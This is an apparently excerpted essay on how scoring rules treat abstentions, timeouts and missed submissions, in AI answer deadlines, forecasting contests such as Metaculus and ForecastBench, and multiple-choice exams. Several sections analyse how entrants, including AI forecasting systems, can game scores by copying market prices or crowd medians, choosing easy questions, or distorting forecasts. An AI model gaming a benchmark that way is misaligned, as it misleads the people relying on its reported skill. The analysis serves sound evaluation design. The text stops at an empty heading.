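People follow the theory only partly. In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014), participants had 0.8 or 1 second to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Under the theory, their accuracy should have fallen to chance near the deadline, but it dipped only slightly, and a model with fixed thresholds could explain the dip. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites other work in which people answered at lower confidence as a deadline approached.

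### When a timeout is cheaper than a guess

Frazier and Yu require the penalty for a timeout to be at least half the penalty for an error. With two possible answers, a guess is wrong at most half the time, so under this condition guessing is never worse than timing out. If the timeout penalty is smaller, they note, an undecided observer may prefer to let the deadline pass, and the range of beliefs in which it keeps waiting may grow over time.

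Common scoring schemes can break this condition. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and a timeout loses M. An error then scores 1 + L points below a correct answer, and a timeout scores 1 + M below. If L = 3 and a timeout scores zero, the timeout's shortfall is only a quarter of the error's. M would have to be at least 1 to meet the condition.

However, the observer in this model cannot abstain. A system that can abstain for 0 points never has to accept a guess with a negative expected score. The band still never widens, as long as a timeout scores no better than an abstention, but the confidence required for an answer falls only to the break-even threshold t, which is 75% at L = 3, instead of to 50%. A system that is still below t at the last moment should abstain, as long as late abstentions lose no points.

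### The value of thinking longer

A language model can also change its confidence by reasoning longer about evidence it already has. Rational metareasoning treats each piece of reasoning as an action with a cost. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson noted in 1968 that decision theory could guide the choice of what to compute, and Russell and Wefald later developed the idea and applied it to a program that plays Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value, which is the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computing involved.

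Suppose L = 3 and the newspaper's assistant is 70% sure of the year a bridge opened, so answering now is worth −0.2 points and abstaining is worth 0. Another minute of searching would move its confidence to 90% or 50%, with equal probability. At 90%, answering is worth 0.6 points. At 50%, answering is worth −1, so the assistant would abstain and score 0. Waiting is therefore worth half of 0.6, or 0.3 points, if the assistant finishes in time. Waiting helps because the assistant can answer if its confidence rises and abstain if it falls, even though its average confidence after the search is still 70%.

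Waiting is worth 0.3(1 − q) − Mq, where q is the probability of a timeout. This is more than abstaining now is worth if q is below 0.3/(0.3 + M).

| Points lost for a timeout (M) | Waiting pays if the risk of a timeout is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 9% |

If a timeout carries no penalty, the scoring never rewards abstaining early. Even with a 95% chance of missing the deadline, the assistant should keep searching, because its expected score is 0.015 points and abstaining would earn none.

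The table assumes timeouts are equally likely whether the search is going well or badly, but this may not hold. In tests by Barazandeh and colleagues, late answers were worth more than ones that arrived on time. Suppose M = 1 and q = 20%, which are within the table's limits, but every timeout interrupts a search that would have ended at 90% confidence. The assistant then reaches 90% in time only 30% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.02 points, and the assistant should abstain at once.

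*Knowing When to Quit* proposes a simpler rule, under which a model that reasons at length stops as soon as its estimated chance of ending with a correct answer falls below the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the abstention reward equivalent to L = 3 is 0.75. The rule would therefore stop the assistant at 70% and lose the benefit of another minute, which is part of the paper's "option value of waiting".

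In exchange, the rule saves computation on attempts that are unlikely to recover. In a test on olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered all of them. When the rule made it abstain on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% under the baseline methods.

More thinking can also make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extended reasoning was associated with models abandoning correct answers, and that the harm began earlier on easy problems than on hard ones. For a model with this weakness, another minute of reasoning can have negative value even without a deadline.

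### Adding the cost of delay to the cost of errors

Some tasks have no single deadline, but every minute of delay does some harm. Research on the early classification of time series covers systems that receive measurements one by one and must decide when they have enough to classify the series. *Alert* (2025) describes the aim as a trade-off between the penalty for a wrong classification and a penalty for delay that depends on when the system decides.

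*Early Classification of Time Series* (2020) treats choosing when to decide as a cost-minimisation problem. For each future moment, the system adds the expected cost of errors to the cost of delay. It decides now only if it expects no lower total later. Suppose an error costs 1 point and each minute costs 0.02, and the system expects an error rate of 30% now, 24% after one minute, 20% after two and 19% after three. The totals are 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.25, so it should plan to decide after two minutes and update that plan as measurements arrive.

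The paper calls a rule that ignores such predictions myopic. Looking only one step ahead can also mislead. At L = 3, a minute that would move the assistant's confidence from 70% to either 74% or 66% is worth nothing on its own, because the assistant would abstain in both cases, but ten such minutes might settle the question.

A hard deadline fits the same framework, as a delay cost that is zero until the deadline and then jumps to the cost of a timeout, so there is no reason to finish early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) attaches a reward to the time at which a statistical test rejects its starting hypothesis. With a hard deadline, every rejection before the deadline earns the same reward. The paper also considers a reward that shrinks exponentially. If its time scale is ten minutes, a decision after ten minutes earns about 37% of what an immediate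 one would. The paper proves that in either case the tester can do as well as possible using only the time and the strength of the evidence so far, without the full history.

### Should a timeout cost more than an abstention?

Two large competitions for automated reasoning programs score giving up the same as running out of time. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes one of them, for programs that check whether software has a required property. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, while a correctly reported violation earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. Any other result scores zero, including not finishing within 15 minutes of processor time. Since each penalty is 16 times the matching reward, a program should answer only if it is at least 94% sure, but it has no reason to give up before its time runs out.

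*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets similar rules for programs that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied. A program gets no points for reporting "unknown" or for timing out. PAR-2, one of the competition's measures, counts every unsolved task as taking twice the time limit, so a program that gives up after one second scores the same as one that reaches the limit without solving the task.

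Equal treatment makes sense in these contests because nobody is waiting to act on an individual answer and another minute might produce a proof. But the organisers have to supply the computing time. The second competition used 9.98 years of processor time in 2025, and the organisers cut the number of tasks for 2026 to keep the total manageable.

In practice, someone is usually waiting for the answer. An editor who learns at 11:52 that the system can't answer still has time to call the archivist, but at noon it is too late. If a test scores abstaining early and timing out both at zero, developers who tune a system on it will favour one that uses all the available time. The extra penalty for a timeout should reflect what the user loses by not being told earlier that no answer was coming.

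The main argument against a heavier penalty for timeouts is that nobody chooses a timeout. A busy server can delay a system that planned its time well, and penalizing delays the system could not foresee gives it no useful guidance about when to stop. A heavy penalty also makes systems abstain too often. At M = 3, the assistant should give up when the risk of a timeout is 10%, although waiting would gain it 0.27 points on average if timeouts were harmless. Such caution is right only if a timeout does as much damage as a wrong year. However, a system can foresee some delays, and starting a long search at 11:58 is its own choice. A tester can separate server delays from those the system caused by recording how much of the delay came from the server.

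If abstaining is impossible, a heavy timeout penalty leads to hastier answers. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* reports an experiment in which 21 people judged the direction of moving dots. The penalty for missing a 1.4-second limit was ten times the penalty for a wrong answer. They missed the limit on a median of 0.14% of trials, but their accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 86.8% when they had no limit. A system that can abstain can also avoid the timeout penalty by abstaining before the deadline.

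### Should early notice earn more than late notice?

Suppose that calling the archivist at 11:52 gives her a 25% chance of finding the year in time, that her answer is worth 0.8 points, and that a call at 11:59 is useless. Abstaining at 11:52 is now worth 0.2 points instead of 0. If a timeout loses 1 point, the assistant should keep searching only if the risk of a timeout is below 8%, whereas before the limit was 23%. Even if timeouts carry no penalty, it should stop once that risk exceeds a third. Rewarding early notice can therefore discourage waiting too long, even without a penalty for timeouts.

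Early abstention can also save money. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) studied systems that send each question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one if necessary. Letting the small models abstain, rather than only the last model, raised the abstention rate by 4.1% on average but cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

Economists have studied the same problem between employers and employees. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an employee who chooses how hard to work on a project, then privately learns how likely it is to succeed. The best contract pays an employee who warns of failure less than one who succeeds, but more than one who fails without warning.

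Rewarding warnings has a drawback if the employer responds to them by cancelling the project. Nobody then finds out whether it would have succeeded, so the employer has less evidence of how hard the employee worked. Levitt and Snyder conclude that the employer should commit in advance to continuing some projects even when they are expected to lose money.

A reward for early abstention could similarly weaken an AI system's incentive to try. Suppose that careful work raises its chance of success from 50% to 80% but uses computing time that carries a penalty of 0.2 points. If success earns 1 point and failure earns 0, careful work adds 0.3 points on average, which is more than the penalty. If the system can foresee its failures and earns 0.5 points for announcing each one early, careful work adds only 0.15 points, and the system scores higher without it.

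A reward of 0.2 points for early abstention also raises the confidence required for an early answer from 75% to 80% at L = 3. This increase is right if early notice is worth 0.2 points to the editor. If nobody can use the extra time, the reward only makes the system withhold useful answers, and a system that abstains immediately on 100 questions earns 20 points without helping anyone.

Deducting points for late abstentions avoids those free points but encourages late bluffing. If abstaining at 11:59 loses 0.2 points, answering becomes better at any confidence above 70%, so an assistant that is 72% sure will give the year instead of saying it doesn't know.

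The assistant could instead warn the editor at 11:52 that it will probably fail, and keep searching while she calls the archivist. Levitt and Snyder show that an employer can obtain honest warnings without paying extra if acting on them does not affect or hide the project's outcome. The same logic applies here because the assistant's result at noon remains visible, and the examiner can score that result without rewarding the assistant for quitting. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) studies systems that can take back an early decision when later measurements no longer support it. False warnings would still need a penalty, since the archivist cannot get back the time she spent.

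## How forecasting contests score missed submissions

In a forecasting contest, people or AI systems submit probabilities for future events, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall by June. An unsure forecaster can submit 50%, which the organisers score like any other forecast, rather than having to guess or leave a blank as in a quiz. But people still skip questions, and bots crash or miss deadlines, so the organisers need a rule for scoring missing forecasts.

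### Why a blank needs its own rule

Most contests use the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

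Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting platform, shows how a simpler rule can fail. If a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, a 5% forecast that a fair die will land on six has a higher expected score (0.80) than the correct forecast of 17% (0.72).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability q, and says so, expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). This is never more than 0.25, the score a 50% forecast always gets. If a blank also scores 0.25, leaving one is never better on average than giving an honest, well-calibrated forecast. There is therefore no confidence threshold below which such a forecaster should abstain, as there is in a quiz that penalises errors. Overconfident forecasters can still do worse than a blank. One who says 95% and is right 60% of the time averages 0.36.

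Other ways of scoring a blank do create a threshold for submitting, but it depends on the other entrants as well as the forecaster's own confidence. If a blank receives the average score of the other entrants, a forecaster should submit only when they expect to beat that average. A forecaster who is 55% sure should therefore submit if the others know even less, but may do better to leave a question blank even when 95% sure if the others are better informed.

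### Metaculus

Metaculus uses two main scores, both based on the log score, and gives 0 for a missed question on either. On the baseline score, a forecast of 50% also gets 0, and a certain and correct forecast gets 100. A forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question gets 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points. A forecast of 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. If 80% is the right probability, the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or about 28 points, which a forecaster gives up by skipping the question. Exaggerating to 90% would reduce the expected score to about 21.

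The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else who answered. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a 0 for a missed question counts as an average performance.

Suppose three other people have forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, and a fourth rightly believes the probability is 80%. Submitting 80% earns the fourth person 8.8 peer points on average. Submitting the median of the other forecasts, 70%, earns 2.8 points if the event happens and 19.6 if it doesn't, which averages 6.2 at the true probability of 80%. In this example, copying the crowd therefore scores better than not submitting whether or not the event happens, and it requires no knowledge of the subject.

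Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, and a forecast stands until its author changes it. In one of the guide's examples, a question is open for five days and a forecaster starts on the second. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. The forecaster did nothing on the fourth day but still earned 49 points because the third day's forecast stood. Under this rule, starting later reduces the score gradually. If 80% is the right probability, someone who enters it halfway through earns 14 baseline points on average, instead of the 28 they would earn by entering it at the start.

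In tournaments, Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores, counting each missed question as 0, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Someone who averages 5 peer points on 100 questions has a total of 500. If they keep the same average but answer only half of the questions, their total is 250 and their claim on the prize money falls by three quarters. Metaculus squares the totals to encourage people to forecast early and on every question.

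Prizes can give forecasters a reason to distort their forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest with five questions, 30 ordinary entrants and one who knew the true probabilities. That entrant finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 17.3% by distorting two forecasts. The benefit of distorting a forecast was much smaller with more than about ten questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that entrants aim for a high expected score instead of a high rank. Metaculus acknowledges that squaring total scores gives forecasters with totals near zero a slight reason to exaggerate, but considers it negligible in a large tournament.

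Until March 2024, Metaculus used a rule that penalised missing forecasts through coverage, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast. The main score compared each forecast with the median of the others. For days before a person's first forecast, Metaculus gave a score of 0, as if the person had entered the median. It then raised e to the power of each forecaster's total score, multiplied the result by their average coverage and divided the prize money in proportion to the products.

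An entrant who copied the median on every question from the start had a total of 0 and full coverage, so the result was e^0 × 1 = 1. Another who answered half of the questions as soon as they opened, and beat the median by a total of 0.7, had a result of e^0.7 × 0.5, which is also about 1, so the two won about the same amount.

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions to limit copying. Under the older rule, this hidden period could count for half or even all of a question's coverage. If it counted for half, anyone who waited to see the crowd's forecast could reach at most 50% coverage.

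AI systems compete under the newer rule in a $50,000 bot tournament that Metaculus started in May 2026, with 300 to 500 questions over the summer. A bot can join at any time and starts with 0 points, which puts it in the middle of the leaderboard, above every bot with a negative total. A developer who expects a bot to lose points would improve its final rank by switching it off. The developer of a good bot has reason to keep it running, because every missed question is a lost chance to earn points.

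Missed submissions can also affect a group's forecast. When Metaculus pools several forecasters into a team for its analyses, it leaves out any member who missed the question and bases the team's forecast on the remaining members.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters with a new round every two weeks. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half about data series, such as whether the number of riots in a country will rise. The questions appear at midnight UTC, and entrants have until 23:59:59 the same day to submit their forecasts (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

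The organisers deliberately keep the window short. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) wanted more questions than people could answer by hand in 24 hours, and each round had 1,000 at the time. They also reasoned that less time would give teams less opportunity to game the system.

Karger and colleagues require AI systems to answer every question. They treat a missing forecast as an error by the model and replace it with a naive forecast, which is the crowd's forecast on the day the submission was due for market questions and 50% for dataset questions.

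*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post analysing the benchmark's data and code, mentions both values without reconciling them. It gives 0.5 as the value for missing forecasts, but also describes an "Imputed Forecaster" whose forecasts match the due-date price on every resolved market question. The organisers' published 2025 rule accounts for both, because the value depends on the type of question. The organisers may have changed the rule for market questions since then, but the Imputed Forecaster's record is consistent with the 2025 version.

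Karger and colleagues concede that some might call the market fill too generous. They chose it so that nobody would gain an advantage simply by collecting prices from market websites. However, it makes a blank a strong entry, because a blank is scored using the market price on the due date, while the price in the prompt is ten days old by then. Across 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the due-date price was the better forecast, with an average Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older price.

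Dominus also reports that a model needs 95% coverage to appear on the leaderboard. This prevents an entrant from leaving all its market questions blank and collecting the market's score. Karger and colleagues found that the top models submitted valid forecasts on every question, so filling in missing forecasts did not affect them.

### The Good Judgment contests

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran in the early 2010s. According to participants, the project gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of those in their group who answered it. Participants could therefore improve their standing by answering only the questions on which they expected to beat the median, even if those questions were hard. In the discussion of *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project*, one participant describes planning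 to game the scores by picking questions they could forecast well.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, calculates a Brier score for each day on which a forecaster has an active forecast, then averages those scores. Days before the first forecast receive no score, so there is no direct penalty in this average for skipping a question or starting late. Once a forecaster submits a forecast, the site reuses it each day until the forecaster changes it.

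A forecast that the site carries forward as a fallback can go out of date. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a minister will resign within 100 days, and the risk is the same every day. If the minister is still in office after 80 days, the forecast should have fallen to about 7%. If the forecaster has forgotten the question, their forecast is still 30%, which adds about 0.05 to their expected Brier score for that day.

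### Epidemic and energy forecasts

Scientific forecasting projects often have missing forecasts for legitimate reasons. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to the forecast-scoring software package scoringutils, uses COVID-19 data from four models. One model forecasts deaths but not cases, and another is missing some death forecasts. If an analyst averages each model's scores, the averages cover different sets of tasks.

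The analyst can restrict the comparison to targets that all four models covered, but in this example that removes every forecast of cases. Requiring only three of the four models to cover a target keeps all the data, but the models' averages still cover different targets. The analyst can also compare two models at a time on the targets they share.

The software can also fill in missing scores. The harshest option gives a model the worst score that any model received on the target, and the mildest gives it the mean. An analyst can instead use the score of a simple baseline model. The guide calls this a reasonable default when a suitable baseline exists, but says the choice of baseline needs more research.

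The guide recommends finding out why forecasts are missing before choosing a method. A model that doesn't cover certain cases has abstained by design, while one that missed a submission deadline has timed out.

Predico's *Intraday Evaluation*, the draft rules of an energy forecasting platform, is stricter. Participants submit a forecast every hour for the next 24 hours, so 24 successive forecasts cover each moment. If someone skips an hour, the platform uses their previous forecast. If there isn't one, it looks for a forecast they made a day or more ahead. If it still can't fill one of the 24 slots, the participant is disqualified for the whole day and gets the 75th-percentile error among those who qualified, which is worse than about three quarters of their errors.

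In one of Predico's examples, a participant starts late and leaves 11 slots empty. The other 13 forecasts are good, with squared errors of about 2 to 4, but the day does not count. A single forecast from the day before would have filled the 11 slots with squared errors of about 13 to 17, and the day would have counted.

This rule makes a rough early forecast useful as insurance. It also gives a participant little reason to keep working on a day that has already failed, and a weak forecaster might prefer the penalty to their own score. To discourage that, Predico counts a failed day against eligibility for its monthly league. It doesn't penalise participants for hours when the platform held no session.

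### What silence costs at 80% confidence

The table compares these rules for a forecaster who rightly believes that an event has an 80% chance. As before, three other people have forecast 50%, 70% and 90%. The market price, where there is one, is 70%. The rows for the mean and worst scores apply two scoringutils options to Brier scores.

| What a blank receives | Expected score for submitting 80% | Expected score for a blank | Cost of silence |
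|---|---|---|---|
| 0 baseline points (Metaculus) | 28 points | 0 points | 28 points |
| 0 peer points (Metaculus) | 8.8 points | 0 points | 8.8 points |
| A forecast of 50% (ForecastBench, dataset question) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| The market price (ForecastBench, market question) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The group's median score (Good Judgment Project) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The mean score of the others | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
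| The worst score of the others | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| No score (Good Judgment Open) | 0.16 | none | depends on the forecaster's average |

The 28 baseline points and the 0.09 Brier points are the same penalty in different units, since both rules treat a missed submission as a forecast of 50%. The worst-score rule is so harsh because it picks the worst forecast after the outcome is known. If the event happens, a missed submission gets the score of the person who said 50%, and if it doesn't, the score of the person who said 90%.

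If a forecaster would have answered 80% on a market question but submits nothing, their expected score worsens by (0.8 − m)², where m is the market price. The loss is zero if the price is already 80%. The formula assumes that 80% is the correct probability. If the market price is closer to the truth, submitting the forecast gives a worse expected score than leaving the question blank.

By August 2026, 442 of the 527 AI entries on ForecastBench that Dominus tested had scored significantly worse than the due-date price on market questions. None had scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Under the published rule for missing forecasts, those 442 entries would have scored better on these questions by leaving them all blank, if the coverage requirement had allowed it.

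The two strongest entries were an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. They beat the market price by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points per question, respectively. Both results are significant without the correction, and Dominus considers it fair to omit it because other people had singled out these two entries beforehand. Under the market fill, forecasters this good do score worse by skipping questions, by about 0.02 points per question.

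### Choosing easy questions

When a platform ranks forecasters by their average Brier score on the questions they answered, they can improve their rank by avoiding uncertain events. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should answer only when the probability is below 20% or above 80%, even if they know the exact probability of every event. For someone with an average of 0.04, any forecast between 20% and 80% will make the average worse, whatever the outcome.

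Scoring forecasters against the crowd can still discourage them from answering if the platform averages the scores. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows that it won't happen. A forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025 Brier points. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average, so this perfect answer would lower their average. If the platform adds up the differences instead, any forecast that is expected to beat the crowd raises the forecaster's expected total.

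Requiring forecasters to answer every question stops them from choosing which to answer, but people have limited time. The Social Science Prediction Platform ranks only users who have made at least 10 numeric forecasts across at least 5 studies. This keeps someone from ranking first with one lucky forecast, but users can still choose which forecasts to make.

Organisers can also adjust scores for question difficulty. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues use a method from educational testing to estimate each forecaster's skill. The method accounts for how difficult each question was and how well it separated strong forecasters from weak ones.

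ForecastBench uses a simpler adjustment, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced in *How well can large language models predict the future?* to compare forecasters who had answered different questions. On a market question, the market's own Brier score measures difficulty, so a bad score counts less against a forecaster if the market also scored badly. Dominus reports that in the organisers' simulations, rankings based on the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

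Even after the adjustment, an average forecaster would gain by choosing questions on which the market was unsure. Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035 Brier points, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the strongest 90 entries, the difference was only 0.013.

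### Copying the crowd

If a missed question earns zero and the platform adds up scores relative to other forecasters, copying the crowd's forecast on every question earns more than skipping questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the Brier score. The average of several different forecasts always scores better than those forecasts do on average, so someone who submits it gains points without knowing anything about the question. In 2021 one of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median. Metaculus has since replaced the points system this estimate was based on.

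Copying the crowd also makes its average forecast slower to reflect news. People who copy to collect points rarely come back to update, so the platform averages new forecasts with copies of old ones.

AI systems also copy market prices. ForecastBench gives its own models the market price in the prompt on its tournament leaderboard, which allows tools and other aids. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. GPT-4.5 was the top model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* suggests that other entrants probably use a similar shortcut, looking up live prices when they submit. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

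Dominus calculated that submitting the price from the prompt unchanged would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's market index, where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% gets 50. The organisers' own models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than copying would have. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, beat the copying score by 4.7 points.

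Some outside teams submit forecasts very close to the market price. In one top-30 entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. Dominus cautions that this doesn't prove copying, since outside teams don't publish their prompts.

A forecast can be close to the market price and still contain some new information. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much combining a model's forecast with the price improved the prediction. Across about 371,000 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the gain was about 0.001 on the log-score scale. For superforecasters it was about 0.09, though this figure comes from a single round with few questions. Vaticinus develops its own forecasting systems.

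Vaticinus also points out that subtracting the market's score from everyone's score doesn't change the ranking if all entrants answer the same questions. But it does change the effect of scoring a missed question as zero. Zero is a perfect result on the ordinary Brier score, but after the subtraction it is the result for matching the market.

Sempere and Lawsen propose a way to remove the reward for copying. A platform could assume that everyone has forecast the crowd's median until they submit something else, and then average each forecaster's score over all questions. Copying the median and submitting nothing would earn the same score, so nobody would need to copy by hand. Forecasters who left a bad median uncorrected would also share its bad score. However, people who forecast first, before there is a useful crowd, would get no extra reward. ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts on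 market questions in much the same way. Dominus recommends also publishing the score that a copier would get, so that readers can see which entrants improve on it.

### Waiting for better information

When days without a forecast go unscored, forecasters can improve their average score by waiting. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and a forecaster is 60% sure of the answer for the first 20 days and 95% sure for the last 10. If they forecast from the start, their expected Brier score is 0.18. If they wait until day 21, it is 0.05. The contest then has no forecast from them for the first 20 days, when an early warning would have been most useful.

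Under the Metaculus baseline score, the same forecaster expects 25.7 points for starting at once and 23.8 for waiting. The early forecast adds little because 60% is only slightly better than chance, but it no longer lowers the expected score. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* proposes going further by making earliness part of the definition of a good forecast. In its example, predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% is worth more 365 days before the figure is published than 5 days before.

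Time-averaging causes a different problem when a question can close early. Consider a question with a 10% chance of resolving as "yes" after two weeks. Otherwise, it resolves as "no" after a year. The platform averages Brier scores over the time that the question was actually open. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says p for two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

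0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

This is lowest at p = 74%, even though the forecaster believes the probability is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw in the rule that Good Judgment Open and several related platforms used. They also describe a question there about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The crowd's forecast was far too high at first. They doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately, since people can pick up such habits by learning from their scores.

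The fix is to divide by the time the question was scheduled to be open. The first two weeks then have the same weight whatever happens, and the best forecast is 10%. Metaculus does this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as 0. Forecasters who were right sometimes complain that their scores are surprisingly small.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the original tournament, but that the other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

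## How people respond when exams penalise wrong answers

A student taking a multiple-choice exam can only mark an option or leave the question blank, whereas an unsure forecaster can submit 50%. The examiner therefore has to decide how much worse an error should be than a blank. Examiners have been setting that penalty for decades, and some have changed or dropped it, so we can see how people respond to it.

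### Formula scoring

When multiple-choice tests came into wide use, critics objected that students could gain marks by guessing. Examiners responded with formula scoring, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*. A student with R right answers and W wrong ones, on questions with k options each, scores

R − W/(k − 1).

Blanks earn nothing, so the error penalty L is 1/(k − 1). A blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k. Its expected score is

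1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

On a question with five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A student who guesses blindly on 20 such questions can expect 4 right and 16 wrong, for a total of 4 − 16/4 = 0, the same as for leaving all 20 blank.

The confidence threshold at this penalty is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, the same as the success rate of a blind guess. Anyone who knows something useful about a question is above it. Frary gives the example of a student who can rule out two options on each of 24 five-option questions. Guessing among the other three should produce 8 right answers and 16 wrong ones, a gain of 4 points over leaving them all blank. Formula scoring therefore removes the gain from blind guessing, but students can still gain by answering when they have little confidence. An examiner who wanted students to answer only when they were at least 75% sure would have to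 deduct 3 points per error, twelve times as much.

Early instructions obscured this by telling students not to guess. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored the instruction would probably outscore equally able students who obeyed it. Most instructions now encourage students to guess whenever they can eliminate an option, but according to Frary, surveys confirm that some students still expect guessing to lower their scores. A blog post, *a better way to fill in those missing bubbles in the standardized test* (2026), similarly complains that people mistook the quarter-point deduction on the SAT, the US college admissions test, for a penalty on guessing.

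The deduction affects the ranking only if some students leave blanks. If everyone answers all N questions, W equals N − R and the formula score is (kR − N)/(k − 1). This score increases with R, so it ranks students in the same order as the number of right answers.

Without a deduction for wrong answers, students who are running out of time should mark the remaining questions at random, so timeouts get recorded as guesses. Frary therefore thinks formula scoring is worth considering for tests of speed, and for very hard tests with low pass marks. But under formula scoring, some students spend so long deciding whether they know enough to guess that they don't reach the end. Blanks after a student's last answer are a sign of this, since they are probably timeouts, while blanks in the middle of the paper are abstentions.

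### When the penalty changed

The SAT dropped its quarter-point deduction for wrong answers in 2016. Chile had removed the deduction from its national university entrance exam earlier, starting with the December 2014 exam. The Council of Rectors, which oversees the exam, gave its reasons in *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*. The council wanted to measure knowledge without the pressure of deciding whether to skip a question, and the consulting firm Pearson had recommended the change the year before.

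Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, compared the gaps between women and men before and after the Chilean reform to test whether the deduction had put women at a disadvantage. An easier exam or better teaching would probably affect both sexes, so a change in the gap is better evidence about the penalty than a change in the average score. Women had been skipping more questions than men, and that gap shrank once students no longer lost points for wrong answers. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high performers.

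The penalty was not the only source of the gender gap in scores. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language*, which covers Chilean students from 2015 to 2020, found that the mathematics gap still widened on the competitive entrance exam, even though the exam no longer deducted marks for wrong answers.

A mistake in the exam instructions the year before the reform gives a cleaner test of how students respond to a different rule. In December 2013, 439 students in San Bernardo received instructions for the language test saying that wrong answers would lose no points, although the deduction still applied. The Council of Rectors' *Liceo de San Bernardo* reports that they left significantly fewer questions blank than earlier candidates from the same district and test site, and than students in two other classrooms at the school who had the correct instructions. All the groups had prepared for an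 exam with a deduction, so the instructions probably caused the difference. The Council marked the 439 papers by the rule the students had read.

An examiner can also make guessing more attractive by offering fewer options while keeping the penalty the same. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues studied such a change in a professional exam. Before the change, a blind guess lost marks on average; afterwards, it was worth zero on average. Candidates answered about nine more questions each in 2015 than in 2014, according to WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions*. Men and women left about the same number of blanks on average, but women skipped more than men in the top half of the results, and men skipped more than women in the bottom fifth.

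### Who leaves questions blank

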